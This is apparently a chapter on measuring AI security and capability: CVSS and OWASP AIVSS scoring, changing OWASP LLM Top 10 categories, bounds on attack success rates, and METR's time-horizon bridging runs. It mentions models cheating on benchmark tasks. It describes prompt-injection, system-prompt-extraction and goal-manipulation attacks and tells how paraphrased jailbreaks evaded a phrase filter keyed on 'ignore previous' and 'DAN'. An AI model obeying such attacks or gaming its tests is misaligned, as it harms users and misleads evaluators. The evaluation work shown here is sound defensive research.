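The 7.4 in the September report might be a severity score rather than a score based on attack results. Security teams give the weaknesses they find severity scores based on how much harm an attacker could do with each one. These scores often run from 0 to 10 too, with 10 being the worst.

### What CVSS rates

FIRST, an association of security teams, maintains the best-known severity score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CVSS rates one software vulnerability at a time. *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a score of 9.6 for a flaw in software that connects AI agents to outside tools. The flaw let attackers run their own code. The score doesn't measure how many attackers have tried to exploit the flaw or how often they succeeded.

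In CVSS version 3.1, the scorer answers eight questions about the flaw (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023, *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*). Four are about the attack, such as whether it works over the internet and whether the attacker needs an account. One asks whether the damage can spread to other components, and three ask how badly an attack would harm the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula turns the answers into a base score. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 count as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High, and 9.0 or higher as Critical.

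FIRST emphasises that CVSS measures severity, not risk. A company assessing its risk also has to consider how likely an attack is and how much it would harm the business.

### How AIVSS adds the agent to the score

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, argues that a flaw can do more harm in an AI agent than in ordinary software. Its example is a flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a database. This is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an agent might read the database, work out what the contents mean and email them to a competitor. OWASP therefore created AIVSS, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which adds to a flaw's CVSS score according to what the agent can do. The latest version appears to be 0.8, which Huang (2026), one of the project's leaders, announced in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

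The equation in v0.8 has two steps:

uplift = (10 − C) × (F/10) × T

AIVSS = (C + uplift) × M.

C is the flaw's base score in CVSS v4.0, the successor to v3.1. F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They cover the agent's autonomy, tools, use of natural language for control, awareness of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, ability to change identity, contact with other agents and ability to modify itself. Autonomy, for instance, scores 0 if a human approves every action, 0.5 if the agent acts alone only when little is at stake, and 1 if it acts alone in production or critical systems.

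T, the *threat multiplier*, is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M, the *mitigation factor*, is 1 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial safeguards, and 0.67 for strong, validated ones.

If M is 1, and k stands for (F/10) × T, the equation simplifies to

AIVSS = (1 − k) × C + k × 10.

The AIVSS score is a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10, with more weight on the 10 for more capable agents. Of the ten example flaws OWASP scores this way, three are Critical under CVSS alone and seven are Critical under AIVSS.

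### The same flaw with less autonomy

One of the ten examples resembles an attack on the customer-service agent. An attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift the goals of a long-running online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. OWASP gives this a CVSS score of 2.1, which is Low, and a factor sum of 6.5. With a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation, the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, and the AIVSS score is 7.1, or High.

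The factor sum includes 0.5 for autonomy. Suppose the operator starts having an employee approve every action, so the scorer lowers autonomy to 0 and changes nothing else. The table shows the effect of this change and of two others that also leave the model and the flaw unchanged.

| Change to OWASP's example | Calculation | AIVSS | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 | 7.1 | High |
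| A human approves every action | 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.60 × 0.97 | 6.7 | Medium |
| No exploit is known yet | 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.50 | 4.7 | Medium |
| Strong safeguards | (2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97) × 0.67 | 4.7 | Medium |

Adding human approval lowers the score from 7.1 to 6.7, although nobody has fixed the flaw, retrained the model or run a new attack. The injected prompts may shift the assistant's goals as often as before. The lower score may well be justified, because an employee can stop some harmful actions, but the scorer has assumed that benefit. Only a test of the assistant and the approval step together would show how many harmful actions the employee catches.

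Fixing the flaw, on the other hand, hardly changes the score. If a patch reduced C from 2.1 to 0, the equation would still give 6.3. Nobody would normally score a flaw that no longer exists, but this shows how little of the 7.1 comes from the flaw. OWASP acknowledges that patching has little effect on the score in such cases, and advises companies to restrict the agent instead. That is sensible for prompt injection, which is hard to eliminate, but a developer who made the assistant much harder to manipulate could see almost no change in its AIVSS score.

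### Ordinal and interval scales

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are *ordinal*, which means they rank flaws by severity but don't measure how much more severe one is than another. A flaw that scores 8 ranks above one that scores 4 but isn't necessarily twice as severe, and a drop from 9 to 8 may be a much larger reduction in severity than a drop from 5 to 4. On an *interval* scale, such as temperature in Celsius, drops of equal size represent equal differences.

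OWASP therefore tells users not to average the scores. Suppose attackers could cause $10,000 of damage with a flaw that scores 3, $100,000 with one that scores 7 and $5 million with one that scores 9. System A has a 9 and a 3, and system B has two 7s. B has the higher average score, 7 against 6, but the flaws in A could cause $5.01 million of damage and those in B only $200,000. An evaluator with reliable damage figures could average those instead.

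Averages are especially misleading in a comparison over time. If the March assessment finds flaws that score 9, 5 and 4, the average is 6. If the company then fixes the two less severe flaws, the September average rises to 9, although the agent has fewer flaws. It would be better to report one Critical and two Medium flaws in March and one Critical flaw in September.

OWASP also advises users to treat scores in the same band as equal, and to act on differences that cross a boundary. This stops people from arguing over 9.4 and 9.7, but because of where the boundaries lie, a flaw at 7.0 counts as equal to one at 8.9 and different from one at 6.9.

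The equation is hard to reconcile with OWASP's warning. It subtracts the CVSS score from 10 and multiplies the result, which makes sense only if the size of the difference between CVSS scores is meaningful.

### Equal ranges, different versions

OWASP's earlier version, v0.5, also gives scores from 0 to 10, but it uses a different equation:

AIVSS = (C + F)/2 × T.

Both versions score the same ten risks, with identical CVSS answers for most of them. The fourth column below applies the v0.8 equation to the v0.5 factor sums, to separate the effect of the new equation from the effect of the new factor scores.

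| Risk | CVSS v4.0 | AIVSS v0.5 | v0.5 factor sum in the v0.8 equation | AIVSS v0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 8.7 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.7 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 8.9 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

In the supply-chain example, an attacker plants malicious code in a library that the agent loads. OWASP originally judged that the agent's abilities add little to such an attack, so it gave the attack a factor sum of 1. In v0.5, that low sum lowered the average to 5.0. In v0.8, the factors can only add to the CVSS score, so the same judgement gives 9.4. The risk also moved from eighth of ten to joint third, so readers can't rely on the ranking across versions either.

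A company that changed versions between its March and September reports could therefore rate an unchanged flaw Medium in the first and Critical in the second. If the March report includes C, F and T, a reader can put them into the newer equation, as in the table. The result is approximate because v0.8 replaced one of the ten factors, the agent's ability to plan, with the agent's use of natural language for control.

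CVSS v3.1 and v4.0 scores don't match either. An assessor using v3.1 answers one yes-or-no question about whether the damage can spread, while v4.0 requires separate ratings of the harm to the vulnerable system and to the systems beyond it. A v3.1 score doesn't contain enough information to fill in these ratings. The v4.0 calculator also works differently. It places the flaw in a group of similar ones, looks up the score that experts gave the group, and subtracts a little if the flaw is milder than the worst in the group.

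The goal manipulation flaw scores 2.1 (Low) in CVSS v4.0 but 4.2 (Medium) in v3.1, using the official v3.1 formula and the answers closest to the v4.0 ones. Entering 4.2 into AIVSS would give 7.9 instead of OWASP's 7.1. OWASP tells users not to enter v3.1 scores, but *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, an unofficial tool that sorts flaws by severity, accepts both versions, so a flaw's place in its list may depend on which version someone used.

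### How far human scorers agree

Two people may score the same flaw differently even when they use the same version of CVSS. Wunder and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to score common vulnerabilities with v3.1. The users disagreed about how an attacker reaches the system, whether another person has to take part and whether the damage spreads, even for some of the most widespread types. The disagreements had more to do with the questions than with the scorers' experience, so more training may not remove them.

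Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings. The share of ratings that changed could be much lower. Each person was meant to score four flaws, so if changing one rating was enough for a person to be counted, a 25% chance of changing each rating would produce the 68%.

The follow-up group were volunteers. The participants said about ten people usually take part in a company's evaluation, so individual survey answers may vary more than company scores. The study covers ordinary software flaws and doesn't measure agreement on AIVSS, which adds ten more judgements. CVSS v4.0 has also since replaced the question about whether the damage spreads.

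OWASP's own example shows how those judgements could differ. A CVSS score depends partly on whether a person *other than the attacker* has to take part in the attack. OWASP rates goal manipulation as requiring active participation because the attacker has to talk to the assistant. The attacker's own participation doesn't count under the CVSS definition, and changing the answer to "none" would raise the score.

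OWASP also gives the assistant a 1 for self-modification, because the attack changes its goals. But under OWASP's guidelines, a 1 is for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code, and a 0.5 is for those that can change only their own prompts or settings. A second scorer could reasonably choose 0.5, which would make the result 6.7, or Medium, the same as putting a human in charge of every action.

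Such disagreements change the AIVSS score more when the flaw's CVSS score is low. A half-point difference on one factor moves the AIVSS score by 0.38 if the CVSS score is 2.1, but by only 0.03 if it is 9.4.

### Deciding what to repair first

About 85% of the CVSS users in the survey considered the system inconsistent, but 80% found it useful. Even a rough score can help a company decide what to fix first.

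The ASR isn't enough for that on its own. Suppose one attack gets the customer-service agent to write a rude poem 30% of the time, and another gets it to send a stranger some customer's records 1% of the time. The company should almost certainly deal with the second attack first, and a severity score helps show why. But the company should keep severity and ASR separate. If the poem has a severity of 2 and the leak a severity of 9, multiplying severity by ASR puts the poem first, with 0.6 against 0.09 for the leak. Multiplying treats the leak as only four and a half times as bad as the poem, and an ordinal scale doesn't support that ratio.

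Neither CVSS nor AIVSS has an input for how often an attack succeeds, so their severity scores complement the ASR but are weak evidence of a change in behaviour. If the ASR for an attack on the agent fell from 12% to 6%, every answer on the scorer's form could stay the same. An agent that falls for a trick every time could even score lower on the unpredictability factor than one that falls for it occasionally, because consistent failure is predictable.

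A reader can still learn something from two AIVSS scores if the reports include the inputs. The standard output in v0.5 included the CVSS score and the factor sum, but v0.8 makes them optional. With the version number and every input, including the ten separate factor scores, a reader could see that the new approval step lowered the score from 7.1 to 6.7. Without them, the reader couldn't rule out that the scorer had simply judged self-modification differently.

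## Threat lists that differ or leave gaps

An AIVSS score describes a flaw that somebody has already found. The flaws an evaluator finds depend partly on the threat catalogue, and the March and September assessments of the customer-service agent share only four categories. An evaluator who takes categories from a published list can end up with the same mismatch just by using the latest edition.

OWASP publishes a widely used threat list, the Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications. It has three editions, labelled 2023, 2025 and 2026.

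### How the categories changed

For the 2023 edition of its list, OWASP (2023) assembled nearly 500 experts, who wrote up 43 threats and cut these to ten over several rounds of voting. An assessment can therefore cover all ten categories without testing a threat that the experts voted out.

OWASP (2024) announced the next edition in November 2024 but labelled it 2025, so the date of a report doesn't always show which edition the evaluator used. Here are the two lists, matched as closely as possible:

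| 2023 edition | 2025 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | LLM01 Prompt Injection | One type of attack now has its own category |
| LLM02 Insecure Output Handling | LLM05 Improper Output Handling | Renamed |
| LLM03 Training Data Poisoning | LLM04 Data and Model Poisoning | Widened |
| LLM04 Model Denial of Service | LLM10 Unbounded Consumption | Widened to include unexpected costs |
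| LLM05 Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | LLM03 Supply Chain | Renumbered |
| LLM06 Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Renumbered |
| LLM07 Insecure Plugin Design | – | Removed |
| LLM08 Excessive Agency | LLM06 Excessive Agency | Widened |
| LLM09 Overreliance | LLM09 Misinformation | Reworked |
| LLM10 Model Theft | LLM10 Unbounded Consumption, in part | Partly merged |
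| – | LLM07 System Prompt Leakage | Added |
| – | LLM08 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Added |

Not all the attacks in the added categories were new. The 2023 edition already lists getting a model to repeat its system prompt as an example of prompt injection. Suppose an evaluator has 20 prompt-injection tests based on that edition, and four of them try to extract the system prompt. All four work, and so does one of the other 16, which gives an ASR of 25% for Prompt Injection. If the evaluator repeats the tests with the same results but sorts them by the 2025 edition, System Prompt Leakage has an ASR of 100%. The ASR for Prompt Injection falls to 1 in 16, or about 6%, even though the agent is just as vulnerable as before.

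Tests from a removed category can belong in different categories of the newer list. The 2023 edition's Insecure Plugin Design category describes a plugin that lets an attacker reach other customers' vector stores, databases that an AI system searches for relevant text. A test for this would now fit Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. In another example from the same category, an attacker uses a hidden instruction to transfer ownership of someone's code. A test for that would fit Prompt Injection or Excessive Agency.

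Model Theft is harder to place. Copying a model by sending it large numbers of queries can count as unbounded consumption, but stealing the model file from a server doesn't fit there. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* describes the category as dropped. The security company Tripwire counts two new categories, while Pillar Security's *Strengthening LLM Security* counts three, probably because it treats a reworked category as new.

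The category numbers are also unreliable because their meanings change between editions. LLM07 meant Insecure Plugin Design in 2023 and System Prompt Leakage in 2025. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists Misinformation as the seventh category in the 2026 order. Without the edition, readers can't tell which risk a log entry such as "LLM07: passed" refers to.

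The 2026 edition of the OWASP LLM Top 10 added and removed no categories, but eight of the ten changed position. System Prompt Leakage became Hidden Context Exposure, which covers anything in the model's input that users aren't supposed to see. Improper Output Handling kept its name, but according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* it now explicitly includes both text that can control a computer terminal and programs that automatically fetch whatever a reply links to. Reports based on different editions can therefore use the same category name but cover different attacks.

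### One attack, several categories

Even within one edition, an attack can belong to more than one category. Suppose a customer-service agent follows an instruction hidden in an email and sends a customer's records to a stranger. The attacker used prompt injection, the agent could send the records because it had excessive agency, and the result was sensitive information disclosure. OWASP defines excessive agency as a weakness that allows damaging actions regardless of what made the model malfunction, and it lists prompt injection as one possible cause.

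If ten attacks like this succeed, one evaluator might record ten successes under Prompt Injection and another might record them under Sensitive Information Disclosure. A third might file each attack under all three categories, add up the category totals, and report 30 successes.

Categories overlap more when two assessments use lists from different organisations. MITRE ATLAS catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. The supply-chain category in OWASP's 2023 edition cites the ATLAS technique "ML Supply Chain Compromise". One of OWASP's examples there is poisoned training data, which also belongs under Training Data Poisoning, so the ATLAS technique corresponds to at least two OWASP categories. OWASP's supply-chain category also includes a company that changes its privacy policy so that it can train on customers' data. Because this isn't something an attacker does, it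 has no obvious place in ATLAS.

OWASP also has a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025 and numbered ASI01 to ASI10. Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* explains that a risk moves to the agentic list once the model has tools, memory and the ability to act by itself. But Excessive Agency is still third on the LLM list. The company could reasonably test its customer-service agent against either list, and many of the attacks would appear under both.

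OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls (required safeguards) in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS. A company can use it to find gaps in its defences. It can't convert a result under one catalogue into a result under another, because evaluators who tested linked entries may not have tried the same attacks. Evaluators have to match individual tests to compare results, which is easier if each test carries every label that applies to it.

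### Passed, failed and not tested

For each attack in a catalogue, a system may have passed the test, failed it or not been tested. Software for comparing assessments doesn't always distinguish these cases. HCL AppScan Source, which finds security flaws in ordinary program code, sorts the findings of two assessments into new, common and resolved. HCL Software's *Comparing findings* describes resolved findings as "fixed/missing", meaning that they appear in one assessment but not the other.

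A finding can be missing from a later report because someone fixed the flaw or because nobody looked for it again. Suppose 36 attacks on the customer-service agent worked in March, and 14 of them were in the two categories that the evaluator later dropped. In September, six of the remaining 22 no longer worked. A view like AppScan's would list 20 resolved findings, although the evaluator has evidence for only six fixes. It would also list every success in the four added categories as new, including weaknesses that the agent already had in March.

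| March | September | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | Passed | Evidence of a fix |
| Failed | Not tested | The weakness may still be there |
| Passed | Failed | Evidence that the agent got worse |
| Passed | Not tested | The agent may have got worse since |
| Not tested | Failed | The weakness may be old or new |
| Not tested | Passed | The agent resists this attack now, and may have done so before |

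Sometimes a system seems to pass a test that never ran properly. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) built four simple test servers that imitate AI applications and attacked them with 17 probes, which were prompts and requests. One server had no defences, one had a filter for suspicious phrases, one had limits on use, and the fourth had both defences plus two more. The probes covered five of the ten categories in OWASP's 2025 list. Maiorano left out the other five because the servers had no training data, document index or similar component to attack.

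Testing produced nine findings of sensitive information disclosure on the unprotected server and none on the server with usage limits, which included a maximum of five requests per second. The attack took several steps, and the limited server started rejecting requests before the step that would have leaked the information. An attacker who waited a moment between messages would probably have succeeded.

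The same server also produced no findings for prompt injection. It had no defenses designed to stop such attacks, and other probes had already used up its allowance of requests. In an early run of a later experiment, the server seemed to block at least 98% of attacks, but it blocked none once Maiorano spaced the requests 300 milliseconds apart.

Attempts cut off by a rate limit are much like the unscoreable attempts discussed earlier, but in this case they affected whole categories at once. A report that listed only the findings would have made those categories look free of problems.

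### Bounds on an overall rate

An evaluator who knows how much of the catalogue went untested can still put limits on the overall ASR. Let c be the tested share of the catalogue, weighted by how much each category should count, and let r be the ASR on that share. As with unscoreable attempts, the overall rate R is lowest if every untested attack would have failed and highest if every one would have succeeded:

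cr ≤ R ≤ cr + (1 − c).

A hypothetical system is assessed twice against the same threat catalogue. The first assessment covers 80% of the catalogue and gives an attack success rate (ASR) of 10%, and the second covers 70% and gives an ASR of 5%.

| | Tested share | ASR on that share | Lowest overall rate | Highest overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment | 80% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| Second assessment | 70% | 5% | 3.5% | 33.5% |

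The reported attack success rate has halved, but the overall rate could have fallen by as much as 24.5 percentage points or risen by as much as 25.5, so we can't tell from these figures whether the system got better or worse.

Results for each category would help a lot. Suppose the second assessment covers the same categories as the first, except for one that makes up 10% of the catalogue. If attacks in that category succeeded 45% of the time in the first assessment, they contributed 4.5 percentage points of the 8% minimum. The other 3.5 points came from the other 70% of the catalogue that the first assessment tested, which gives an ASR of 5% there. The ASR on the shared categories was therefore 5% in both assessments, and the apparent improvement came entirely from dropping the worst category.

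Both extremes are unlikely. An evaluator with good reason to think the untested categories are no more than twice as bad as the tested ones could use a much narrower range, but the report should give that reason because the data don't supply it. Even quoting 10% as the overall rate assumes that the untested categories have the same average ASR as the tested ones.

**Weights.** To calculate the bounds, the evaluator must know how much weight the untested part should get. If ten categories count equally and the evaluator skips two, the tested share is 80%. But if those two account for 40% of the attacks the company expects, the tested share is only 60%. An ASR of 10% in every tested category would then allow an overall rate anywhere from 6% to 46%.

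OWASP's ranking doesn't provide these weights, since it gives only an order. The evidence behind the order also conflicts. For the 2026 edition, Superblocks reports that practitioners' opinions counted for 75% and a set of 6,639 real incidents for 25%. Prompt injection came first, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that relatively few recorded incidents involved it. Invicti notes that Misinformation would have ranked far higher by incidents than it did in the vote. An evaluator who weighted the categories by incidents could therefore get a very different tested share from one who weighted them by expert opinion. Neither weighting would necessarily suit a particular customer-service agent, whose risks depend on what it can do and who uses it.

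**Threats outside the catalogue.** Even with perfect weights, the bounds apply only to attacks in the catalogue. Suppose the catalogue is missing a share u of the attacks that matter. In the first assessment above, the rate for all attacks could then be anywhere from (1 − u) × 8% to (1 − u) × 28% + u. If u is 50%, the range is 4% to 64%, and as u approaches 100%, the range approaches 0% to 100%. Nobody knows u, because measuring it would require a complete list of threats, including those nobody has thought of.

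Comparing two threat lists can reveal some of what each leaves out, but not threats missing from both. In 2024 an evaluator could have covered every category in OWASP's 2023 edition and reported full coverage while barely testing how the system retrieves documents. OWASP later added a category for vectors and embeddings because its community asked for guidance on securing document retrieval.

### What a clean result shows

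A category that an evaluator did test may produce no successful attacks at all. This doesn't mean that the true success rate is zero. As with repeated jailbreak attempts, n independent attacks with success probability p all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 50 attempts the bound is about 5.8%, and for 520 attempts, the size of AdvBench, it is about 0.6%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answers.

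Pooling categories can make a result with no successful attacks look stronger than it is for any single category. If an evaluator runs 50 attacks in each of eight equally weighted categories and none succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.75% for the average across categories, but 5.8% for each category.

Kaur asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose the harm rate (the share of prompts that draw a harmful reply) is either 0.1% or 0.05%. With 520 prompts, a system with the higher rate produces a clean result 59.4% of the time, and one with the lower rate 77.1% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a *likelihood ratio* of 0.77. A reader who initially thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher one only slightly, from 50% to about 44%.

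The result is much more informative when harm is more common. If the question is whether the rate is 1% or 0.5%, then 458 clean prompts are enough to shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate. The number of prompts needed for the same shift grows quickly as the rates fall:

| Higher rate | Lower rate | Clean prompts needed to shift the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 4,602 |
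| 0.01% | 0.005% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 0.0005% | 460,514 |

Kaur uses the term *evidential ceiling* for the most a single result can shift the odds under a given limit on testing. With at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 0.0014% (roughly one in 72,000). A company needs another kind of evidence for harms that rare.

On this measure, a single harmful reply can be evidence of a lower harm rate. In 520 prompts, we would expect about five harmful replies at a rate of 1% and between two and three at 0.5%, so finding exactly one favours the lower rate by a factor of almost seven. The reply is still harmful, and the developer should fix whatever caused it.

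All these figures assume that the attempts are independent, which is often false. Test authors tend to write prompts in families, with many versions of one idea, and a system that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average size of a family and ρ measures how similar the results within a family are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With families of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones. The upper bound after a clean result would then be about 2% instead of 0.6%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model that includes the similarity directly.

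When a human attacker adapts to each reply, the independent unit is the whole campaign, so an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last answer, has run one trial. One trial can still be strong evidence. As a hypothetical example, if a campaign breaks a weak system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by nine. If it breaks acceptable systems 85% of the time, a failed campaign multiplies those odds by only 1.5. To estimate how often a campaign breaks weak systems, an evaluator has to try it on a system known to be weak, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report such a check.

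A clean result also covers only attacks like those in the test. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. Most real users aren't attackers, so this comparison doesn't show how much the test prompts differ from real attacks. But without some evidence that they are alike, a clean result can't be used to set an upper limit on how often real attacks succeed.

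### The same category in different words

Maiorano's experiments show how much the choice of prompts can matter within one category. The phrase filter on the test servers looks for eight patterns, such as "ignore previous" and "DAN", the name of a well-known jailbreak. The scanner sends each probe to several addresses on the server, so one probe can produce several findings. On the unprotected server, the 17 probes produced 12 findings for Prompt Injection and three for System Prompt Leakage, and the filter removed all 15.

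The filter was well matched to those probes. Only six of the 17 probes test prompt injection, and the filter has patterns for at least five of the tricks they use, including asking the model to act as a beloved grandmother.

Maiorano then used a separate set of 60 attack templates from the same five categories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote five paraphrases of each, with instructions to keep the attack's purpose but avoid its trigger words. The filter did badly even on the originals, and worse on the 300 paraphrases.

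| Category | Originals blocked | Paraphrases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| LLM07 System Prompt Leakage | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |
| The other three categories | 0 of 32 | 0 of 160 |
| All | 6 of 60 (10%) | 5 of 300 (2%) |

An evaluator using the six probes could report that the filter leaves no findings under LLM01. The same filter lets through 80% of attacks when tested with the 20 templates and 95% when tested with the paraphrases, and these attacks also fall under LLM01. One experiment counts findings and the other counts blocked requests, but that small difference can't explain such a large gap.

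The sizes of the drops are uncertain. System prompt leakage had only eight original templates, so blocking one more or one fewer would have changed the rate by 12.5 percentage points. Maiorano reports that both drops are statistically significant, but the test treats five paraphrases of one template as independent, which they probably aren't. Maiorano also checked only 15 of the 300 paraphrases by hand to see whether they kept the purpose of the original.

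In a further run, Maiorano put a real Gemini model behind the same filter, got identical block rates, and concluded that the model's own safety training added nothing measurable on these prompts. That conclusion is doubtful because the scoring program counted a refusal only if the reply contained the phrase "cannot help with that" or the server returned one of two error codes. Gemini could have refused many of the attacks in other words, and the program would have counted them as getting through.

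The better-supported finding is that the phrase filter fails when the phrases change. The experiment's design partly produces this result, because Gemini had instructions to avoid the words such filters look for, but real attackers also have good reason to avoid them.

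## Testing the same model with the old and new method: METR's time horizons

An evaluator can directly measure how much a new method changes a score by doing a *bridging run*, which tests the same unchanged system with both the old and the new method. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do by themselves, did this when it released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of its main test, in January 2026 (METR, 2026). The test measures capability, not resistance to attack, but METR published results for the same models under both versions, so readers can see how the new version changed the scores.

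### The 50% time horizon

METR gives models tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's length by how long a skilled human takes to do it. For most tasks, it pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest, it relies mainly on expert estimates. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled human two hours, not to how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

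To find the horizon, METR runs the model several times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. METR also uses the same curve to report an 80% horizon, which is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

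Success rates vary a lot between tasks of similar length, which the curve doesn't show. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon therefore depends on which tasks are in the suite.

### A new suite and a new harness

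The original suite had 170 tasks. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. It generally revised or removed tasks because their instructions were confusing, their scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat on them. The 102 original tasks left unchanged make up less than half of the new suite. The number of tasks that take a human at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched from Vivaria, its own harness, to Inspect.

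When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, the highest so far. On Time Horizon 1.1 the same model got 320 minutes. These are the models for which METR's table gives both values, with confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Original horizon, minutes | Time Horizon 1.1, minutes | Change |
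|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |

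METR notes that the new estimates generally lie within the old intervals, and in this table only the November 2023 version of GPT-4 falls outside. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the intervals show how much the horizon might vary if METR had drawn a whole new set of tasks, while the two suites share many tasks. Two results can therefore lie well within each other's intervals and still differ because of the method.

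The table also shows that no fixed multiplier converts old horizons to new ones. Applying the 11% rise for Opus 4.5 to GPT-5's 138 minutes would give 153 minutes, but the measured value is 214. Applying it to the later GPT-4's 8.5 minutes would give 9.4, but the measured value is 3.6.

### Separating the tasks from the harness

A change in the time horizon could come from the tasks or the harness. METR used both harnesses to test five models on the old tasks and three of those models on the new tasks. The last figure for Opus 4.5 comes from METR's main results.

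| 50% horizon, minutes | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | 320 |

For Opus 4.5, changing only the harness lowered the horizon by 7%, and then changing the tasks raised it by 19%. The net rise of 11% therefore understates the effect of the new tasks.

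The results for o3 are harder to separate into a harness effect and a task effect. Moving to Inspect lowered its horizon by 17% on the old tasks but raised it by 3% on the new ones. An evaluator who measured the harness effect on the old tasks and applied it to the new ones would have corrected for a drop that didn't occur there. Some of the difference between the two figures is probably noise.

To check for noise, METR compared each model's success rates in the two harnesses task by task. A hard task is hard in both harnesses, so taking the difference for each task removes most of the variation in difficulty. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, which METR attributes to how Vivaria prompts the model and manages its work. Sonnet 4.5 had the largest rise in the table, from 122 to 164 minutes (about a third), but its task-by-task difference was not statistically significant.

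### What the bridge adds

Suppose a reader has only the old figure for GPT-5 (138 minutes) and the new one for Opus 4.5 (320 minutes). The second is 2.3 times the first. Because METR also tested GPT-5 with the new method, the reader can split that ratio into two parts:

320/138 = (214/138) × (320/214) ≈ 1.55 × 1.50.

The 1.55 is the effect of changing the method on GPT-5's result. The 1.50 is the difference between the two models on the new test, and it is the figure to report. More than half of the apparent gain came from the change in method.

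METR also tested Opus 4.5 with the old method, which put its horizon at 2.1 times GPT-5's. Both ratios are valid, but they differ because the suites contain different mixtures of tasks, and GPT-5 gained more from the new mixture than Opus 4.5 did. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the new suite has a slightly different estimand. A bridging run reveals such a change but can't make the two suites measure the same quantity.

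The same problem affects trends. For models released since 2023, the doubling time of the best horizon fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one, mainly because older models' horizons went down and recent ones' went up. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* presented faster AI progress as the most relevant news in the update, and contrasted it with METR's earlier estimate of a seven-month doubling time. But most of that difference comes from looking at a more recent period. For models released since 2024, the doubling time was already 109 days on the old suite, and it is 89 on the new one. Only this 20-day reduction comes from the change of method, including the change in which models METR measured.

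### What a bridging run needs

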